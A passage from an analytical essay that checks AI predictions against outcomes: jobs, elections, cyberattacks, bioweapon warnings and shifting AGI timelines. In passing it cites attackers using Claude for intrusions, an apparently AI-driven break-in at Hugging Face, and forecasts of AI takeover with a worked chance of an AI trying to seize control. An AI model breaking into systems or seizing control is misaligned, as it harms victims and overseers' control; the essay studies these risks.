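The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would make the diagnoses from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was partly right. A model released in 2017 could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of these look for a single condition in one type of scan, and accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't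 replacing radiologists*.

The advice also left out law and insurance. In the US, software that reads scans without a doctor must meet much stricter regulatory requirements, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover it. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

A popular explanation for the radiologists' survival is that reading scans is only part of their job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, it took up 36% of their time. But that wouldn't have protected them by itself. If AI did all the reading, and the rest of the work grew in line with the number of scans, keeping every radiologist busy would take

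1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

times as many scans. Caseloads rose by only 25% between 2018 and early 2025. One reader of the Works in Progress article also objected that 36% is too low for a typical radiologist, because the study's total included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures. If the true share is 60%, the number of scans would have to rise 2.5-fold.

Faster reading might create some of that demand. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, Americans' use of medical imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Even so, radiologists probably kept their jobs mainly because AI didn't take over the reading. Their example may not reassure professions that lack similar legal and technical barriers.

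Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change, but was right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The mistake may have done some harm. A doctor in training who wrote for The New Republic knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and the US is now short of radiologists.

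### Has white-collar unemployment begun?

In 2025, Dario Amodei warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* about entry-level jobs and 10–20% unemployment in one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. Axios also reported a common view that businesses would switch to AI agents gradually and then suddenly, perhaps in 2026. If a sudden switch has happened, it hasn't shown up in unemployment, which was 4.0% in November.

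The labor market was somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. But even if all of those million still wanted work, the rate would be only about 4.6%, because the labor force is about 170 million people.

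Unemployment could still reach Amodei's range by his deadline. In the recession that began in December 2007, US unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in 22 months. At that pace, a rise from 4% to 10% would take about 26 months, so it could start as late as March 2028 and still finish in time.

In May 2026 Amodei argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive, but in June he was again warning of lasting job losses. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the US labor market and didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Both forecasts could be right if the losses come later than that. McCrory's can be checked first, in July 2027.

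The best evidence for Amodei's view concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Relative to the less exposed group, the exposed group is therefore at

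0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

of its earlier level. This is the 19% gap that newspapers often quote. A year earlier it was 15%. AI has not destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs, since almost half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

The cause is uncertain. Google economists attributed an earlier version of the result to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation has weakened because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the pattern as an early indicator, not an estimate of AI's effect.

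Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations were finding it increasingly hard to get work. Both findings can be true if employers keep their staff but hire fewer new workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern in the US, and Gizmodo reports that an Irish government report found it too.

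French evidence is mixed for a different reason. In a euro-area survey, manufacturing and service companies that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster employment growth, according to the Banque de France (2026). But this result compares companies, and those that are growing anyway may buy more AI. Genre and Parpais report that when the same bank surveyed about 7,000 French companies, they expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years. This finding concerns AI's effect directly, but it is only an expectation.

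The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It reports signs of a slowdown in young people's employment, but warns that some employers blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI could therefore overstate the harm. Any count of layoffs would also miss people who were never hired.

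### Mo Gawdat's signs of 2026

Gawdat said the signs of dystopia would escalate in 2026, before a clear slip in 2027. Nobody can answer the five questions about this warning yet, because they all concern years after 2026, and data from 2026 will mostly serve as the baseline. US unemployment will probably average about 4% in the last quarter of 2026, so the answer to the first question would be "yes" only if the rate reached about 5.5% a year later.

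The same measures offer little support for an escalation in 2026. US unemployment fell from 4.2% in June to 4.0% in November. But the gap for young workers widened, and since Gawdat set no threshold, he could fairly count that as a sign of escalation.

Earlier data also show that causes other than AI could easily produce a "yes". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported that world military spending rose by 9.4% after inflation in 2024, just short of the 10% that the fourth question requires. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza contributed much more to that rise than AI did. Freedom House had reported declining internet freedom around the world every year for more than a decade before Gawdat's warning, so another decline wouldn't show that anything had sped up.

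Gawdat's prediction of AGI by 2026 looks wrong by the usual definitions, given how models did in Epoch AI's November test. He thought AI had already met his own standard for AGI, so by that standard the prediction could not have failed.

### From GPT-2 to the 2024 elections

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

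OpenAI gave no date or probability, so its warning can't be scored. But the case is unusually good evidence about precautions, because OpenAI later released the full model and everyone could see what followed. If the delay had been preventing a surge of fake news, the surge should have come soon after the full release. It didn't, probably because GPT-2's writing became incoherent too easily to be useful. The warning came too early, and OpenAI misjudged the model's ability more than people's intentions, since criminals and propagandists did adopt later models.

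By 2024, people could use AI to produce disinformation. That January, experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and the Forum's report singled out AI as a way to produce them. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

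The disruption many people had predicted did not follow. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. People could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

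These forecasters correctly predicted what the technology could do but misjudged how people would respond to it. Voters had seen misleading clips for years, and false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them. Precautions may have helped a little. US regulators ruled within weeks that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal, and about 20 technology companies promised to act against deceptive election content. But those measures did little about ordinary edited videos, which could equally have misled voters. An effect too small for researchers to detect could still decide a close election, so the result is evidence against predictions of widespread disruption but not against every worry about deepfakes.

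### Hacking came early, and the damage hasn't

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The center handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The increase fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because the count doesn't show how many attackers used AI or whether it made a difference. The costly 2025 attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer, for example, began with impersonation, a technique criminals were using long before chatbots existed.

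In other cases AI's role is clear. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few of their targets.

AI's hacking ability has improved faster than several forecasts predicted. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, arrived months before the comparable model in *AI 2027*. The British forecast covered only attacks by people using AI, so it did not anticipate the kind of break-in that happened at Hugging Face. Yet no AI-enabled cyberattack has caused harm on the scale described in the warnings that gave dates, such as a long nationwide failure of power or payments.

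Precautions could be part of the reason. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and defenders have used AI to find and repair weaknesses. Events will test this explanation, as they did with GPT-2. If open-weight models stay six to ten months behind, some should match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between October 2026 and February 2027. If restricted access held attackers back, serious attacks should become more common after that. If they don't, the likelier explanations are that defenders repaired the most important flaws in time, or that attackers lacked something other than AI.

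### The biological warning of 2023

Amodei also told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI would supply all the missing pieces of a biological attack, so that many more people could carry out a large one. The three-year mark passed in July 2026, and no such attack has happened.

That doesn't make the warning wrong, because Amodei predicted what models would be able to do, not that someone would use them in an attack. He was at least partly right, given the AI Security Institute's results on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. It is much harder to establish whether models can supply every missing piece, since the most convincing test would be to have novices make a weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices significant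 help, though it didn't claim that the model would.

The safeguards may have stopped someone, but they can't easily explain why there have been no attacks at all. An attacker whom Claude refused could have used an open-weight model some months behind. More likely, few people want to attempt such an attack, and most of those who do still fail at the laboratory work. Neither obstacle is permanent, and three years without a large attack would be likely even if the risk were serious. If the yearly chance of one were 2%, there would be a 94% chance of seeing none in three years.

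### Catastrophes that are past their date

Very few people have predicted an AI catastrophe with a deadline that has already passed. Elon Musk came close in November 2014, in an online comment that soon disappeared from the site. He wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was five years away, or ten at most. By November 2024, nothing had happened that most people would put in that category. But Musk gave no probability and didn't define "seriously dangerous", so a defender could say the risk was real and the world was lucky.

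A bet forces both sides to be more exact. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone. If AI hasn't wiped out the people on Earth's surface by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if he won by being right about extinction.

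The terms amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation, which Yudkowsky repays only if humanity survives. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% after inflation, he breaks even when the chance of extinction, *p*, satisfies

200 × (1 − *p*) / 1.02¹³ = 100,

which gives about 35%. At 4% the answer is 17%. The bet therefore reveals beliefs only roughly, and both men may have valued the publicity more than the money. It has three years left to run.

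Other well-known forecasts of catastrophe are also still open. The table shows how each would score if its deadline passed without the event.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Brier score if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, misaligned AI prevents normal life | November 2027 | About 20% | 0.04 |
| Christiano, AI takeover | November 2027 | About 10% | 0.01 |
| Hubinger, AI kills everyone | About 2036 | More than 10% | More than 0.01 |
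| Hinton, extinction | December 2054 | 10–20% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Carlsmith, permanent loss of power (first estimate) | 2070 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.0009 |

None of these forecasts can be scored yet. If AI has caused no large-scale harm by November 2027, Shlegeris and Christiano would score better than a 50% forecast, although critics would probably say that both had been proved wrong.

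## How much confidence a date can bear

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe give dates that are still years away, so nobody can yet check whether they are right. Readers can still ask whether the evidence supports a date as precise as the one given.

### Combining several views

A forecaster who uses base rates, measured trends, models of AI research and expert surveys will have several dates that disagree. It makes more sense to average the probabilities behind these dates, weighting each view by the chance that it is roughly right, than to choose one date or average the dates themselves. Choosing the most convincing date ignores the chance that it is wrong, and averaging 2027 and 2050 gives a date around 2038, which neither view favors.

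The next table does this for TED-AI, using invented numbers. Each percentage is the chance that it arrives by the end of that year.

| View | Weight | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up | 30% | 50% | 70% | 79% | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Measured trends continue steadily | 40% | 5% | 12% | 22% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| Progress is slow, as base rates and some expert surveys suggest | 30% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 15% | 35% |
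| Combined | | 17% | 26% | 33% | 41% | 61% | 76% |

The combined figure for 2027, for instance, is

0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 17.3%.

The combined median falls in early 2033, but the middle 80% of the distribution runs from mid-2027 to after 2045. Someone who believed only the top row would have a median at the end of 2027. A forecaster who gave that row a 70% weight and split the rest evenly would get a probability of only about 36% by that date. So a median of 2027 requires both a model that gives a 2027 median and near certainty that the model is right.

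The weights given to each model are judgments, and forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Three models that all rely on Anthropic's staff surveys should together get little more weight than one.

A forecast of harm is even less certain. The earlier three-step example gave such AI a 30% chance of trying to take control and an attempt a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2035. Combined with the 41% for 2030, the chance of a takeover by then is about 6%. If those two chances stay the same for later arrivals, the chance of a takeover can never exceed 15%, so this forecaster has no median date for one.

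### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes revised dates every few months, so its record shows how well a carefully made date holds up. The table gives its medians, Kokotajlo's first and Lifland's second.

| Published | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AGI or TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028; 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029; early 2032 | – | December 2030; January 2035 |
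| April 2026 | Mid-2028; mid-2030 | – | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | November 2027; January 2030 | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | – |
| November 2026 | – | Probably 2027 (all authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its modal forecast, so it doesn't belong in a table of medians. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Eleven months later, they were persuaded by METR's report that this speed-up was much larger than they had thought.

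The forecasts' conditions changed as well as their milestones. Until August, Lifland and colleagues hadn't settled whether their dates allowed for a government slowdown. They then decided to assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption makes the dates earlier, so it may account for some of the shift since April.

In August, Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. In November, he thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The change in his view was larger than the difference between the dates, because a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder.

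The August forecasts also differed greatly in width, because the forecasters disagreed far more about how late an automated coder could arrive than about how soon. Kokotajlo's middle 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years. According to the chart that Lifland and colleagues published, Halstead's covered 23 years and Lifland's covered 43, although all three began in the first half of 2027.

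### The surprise in November

In Kokotajlo's version of the August model, AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by November as much as METR's report implied. The chance was even lower in the other two versions.

A surprise of that size should happen about once in 25 tries by luck alone, so it doesn't prove that the distribution was too narrow. But it is evidence. Suppose a reader was evenly split between Kokotajlo's model and a wider version in which the speed-up had a 15% chance. Afterward, the reader should give the wider version

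0.15 / (0.15 + 0.04) ≈ 79%.

That calculation assumes the speed-up is known. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. In that case, the model did much better than it seems.

Kokotajlo had slightly narrowed his distribution in August, because three ways of dating the automated coder gave similar answers. The other two forecasters trusted the model less. Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his date later to allow for mistakes nobody had found. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when he put a superhuman coder in 2030 although the model gave December 2028, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate.

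An unknown mistake in a model can make its dates too late as well as too early. Halstead and Lifland allowed for obstacles their model might have missed, but progress was faster than they expected. When forecasters don't know which way a model is wrong, they should move some probability to earlier dates as well as later ones.

### Good updating, or a date that was never solid?

Each revision is defensible. Greenblatt (2025) argues in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI had improved somewhat faster than its historical rate that year, but without the jump that some people had good reason to expect. Such a jump might have taken METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. After a conversation with Greenblatt that month, Kokotajlo put his median for AGI at the end of 2029. The forecasters moved their dates earlier again in 2026, when coding agents improved faster than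 they had expected.

The November revision is defensible too, if METR's evidence is strong enough. Suppose Lifland's probability of a superhuman AI researcher arriving by the end of 2027 rose from 15% to 55%. The odds would go from 15:85 to 55:45, so the new evidence would have to be about seven times as likely if the milestone arrives by then as if it doesn't. A large measured speed-up could plausibly be that informative, though a guess based partly on redacted evidence is less so.

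A less flattering reading is that the evidence never supported any particular date. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later, and by November 2026 his group thought AGI might well come before 2028. Other forecasters also moved their dates back and forth. FutureSearch found that three forecasters who had worked on *AI 2027* drifted toward FutureSearch's own later date during 2025, and that two of them "snapped back" in early 2026. Wiblin (2026) reports that short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models came out, and that opinion then shifted to later dates than people had held before those models.

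Some revisions also had little to do with new measurements. In the history published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland says he moved his date from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Their opinions may have been good evidence, but a forecaster who had spent time around different people might have given a different date.

But medians exaggerate these swings. In the combined distribution above, each year between 2031 and 2035 holds only about 4% of the probability. Shifting eight percentage points from after 2035 to before 2031 would move the median from early 2033 to early 2031. Journalists would report that the forecaster had cut two years off the date, although 92% of the probability hadn't moved.

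The forecasters had reasons for changing their minds, but a date that can move by three years within one year was never accurate to within a year. The AI Futures Project has long accepted this and wrote in January 2026 that it "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". No revision changed the wider claim that AGI might come within a few years and might take decades.

### Can forecasters predict their next revision?

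A forecaster who knows that next month's news will raise their probability from 30% to 40% already has reason to say 40%. Their probability today should therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so they should not expect it to rise or fall on average.

This rule applies to probabilities and not to median dates. In the example, TED-AI has a 41% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without it, that falls to

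(41.0 − 17.3) / (100 − 17.3) ≈ 29%.

If it arrives in 2027, the chance becomes 100%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 29%. The average, 0.827 × 29% + 0.173 × 100%, is still 41%. But if the only news is that nothing has arrived, the median moves from early 2033 to about May 2035. The forecaster can therefore know in advance that there is an 83% chance of having to push the median back by two years. A wide distribution with a good chance of early arrival will usually produce a date that keeps moving later, though critics often treat this as proof of bad forecasting.

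Repeatedly moving a date earlier can be a sign of poor forecasting. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then moved to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all five going in the same direction. The run suggests that Lifland adjusted too little each time, though AI progress could also have surprised him repeatedly. He then moved the date later twice in 2025.

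Tadepalli calls the reaction to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric", noting that people posted about feeling physically ill. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later for most of 2025, so its record doesn't fit the charge of always updating in one direction. A large reaction to one report isn't necessarily biased either. Suppose a forecaster thought SAR had a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 and METR had only a 4% chance of finding a large speed-up. If that finding would raise the forecast to 55%, its absence should lower the forecast only to about 24%.

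Forecasters can easily skip small downward steps like that one, and those who skip them all will drift toward earlier dates. Tadepalli's criticism is a useful check on this drift. Anyone who moved their date earlier after METR's report should also have moved it slightly later when Google DeepMind caught up, or when OpenAI's researchers put a modest value on their newest AI.

### The disagreement in late 2026

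The AI Futures Project thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind faster than most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. Some of his evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI,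 the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer, though spending doesn't measure how much AI helped them.

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In three years, AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without those skills, and that AI companies need them even less than mathematicians do. A company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, so working through a long list of ideas could be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

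The analogy is a good reason to expect rapid progress on well-defined research tasks. But testing a training method takes more chips and time than checking a proof by computer, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Epoch AI also found that models had trouble turning promising ideas into sound experiments. Tadepalli also disagrees with Patel about the present, and doubts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research nearly as much as its staff report. Tadepalli takes no firm position on whether automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence, but finds the case for a delay plausible.

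### What the end of 2027 can settle

Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and forecaster B gives it 10%. The last column shows how much a reader who at first trusted both equally should then trust A's view.

| Outcome | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Chance that A's view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives in 2027 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86% |
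| It does not | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31% |

If the milestone doesn't arrive, B gets a nearly perfect score, but there is still almost a one in three chance that A's view is the better one. It would take four independent misses like this to bring that chance below 5%, and a forecast for 2027 can be tested only once.

Closer forecasts are even harder to tell apart. If "likely" means 60% to the AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz's figure is 45%, a reader who began by thinking each equally credible would put 57% on the AI Futures Project's forecast being the better one if AI arrived by the date, and 42% if it didn't. The outcome will probably never settle that argument. Agreeing on intermediate questions, such as how much AI speeds up research in mid-2027, would help.

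Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed a different test. If the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025, people who focus on AI doom should stop and seriously reconsider. Committing to this in advance makes it harder to keep moving the date back. Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", and the answer already depends on which evidence is used. AI's measured abilities have changed greatly, with METR's time horizon up about 27-fold since March 2025, but someone who looked at unemployment might think little had changed.

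### How far ahead can people see?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has tested political forecasts since the 1980s, found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance as their forecasts approached five years ahead. He and his colleagues later scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about risks up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Nuclear arsenals and borders both change slowly, which should make them easier to forecast than AI.

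In 2019, Muehlhauser reviewed past attempts at long-range forecasting and concluded that they show little about how accurate such forecasts can be. Many were too vague to check, few came with probabilities, and researchers had rarely compared them with a simple rule such as assuming no change. Some people may forecast well over decades, but no known record proves it. Gawdat's three-year range for the end of his dystopia therefore implies a precision that no forecaster has shown.

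### When a narrow date is reasonable

A forecaster who names a single year should be able to point to most of the following:

- a measurement of how far away the event is, with a known threshold
- few remaining steps, with familiar durations, as when a data center is already under construction
- agreement between methods that use different data and that different people designed
- earlier forecasts whose ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should have
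- recent revisions that are small compared with the stated range

A forecast that public models will reach a 40-hour time horizon by spring 2027 does fairly well on this list. The target is less than one doubling away, so even the slower trend would reach it in time. A forecast of SAR in 2027 does much worse, because nobody has a good test of how far AI's research taste is from that of the best humans, the methods share much of their evidence, and the forecasters have moved their dates by years. A high probability for 2027 may still be right, but the forecast should also leave a substantial chance of much later dates.

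### Planning when the date stays wide

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow or if it fails when AI takes longer. That means starting slow preparations early without betting everything on an early date. A government can decide when to start without knowing the year TED-AI will arrive. Suppose it needs two years to train inspectors for AI companies. In the combined distribution, TED-AI has a 26% chance of arriving before they are ready if training starts in January 2027, and a 33% chance if it starts a year later. If having inspectors in time is worth $1 billion, the earlier start is worth about $70 million more, before subtracting any extra cost of starting early.

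Early dates may deserve more attention than their probability suggests, because people would have less time to prepare. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo seemed much less pessimistic about superintelligence arriving after 2030 than before, and its author agreed. The commentary also notes that nobody connected with *AI 2027* gave transformative AI more than a 95% chance within twenty years, so training new researchers could still be worthwhile even if the work takes a decade. Williams argues that because sceptics have no decisive argument against short timelines, the possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

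Individuals can apply the same reasoning. Someone who spends their retirement savings because they expect the world to change completely in 2028 will be in trouble if it doesn't. In the example, there is a 24% chance that TED-AI won't have arrived by the end of 2045. A person loses much less by keeping some savings in cash and learning skills that are useful either way than by being wrong about the year.

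Decision-makers can also tie actions to events instead of dates. For example, Anthropic has promised extra precautions once AI progress reaches a certain pace, whether that happens in 2027 or 2035. Somebody has to measure that pace, and a government using such a trigger would need its own access to the measurements and a threshold low enough to leave time to respond.
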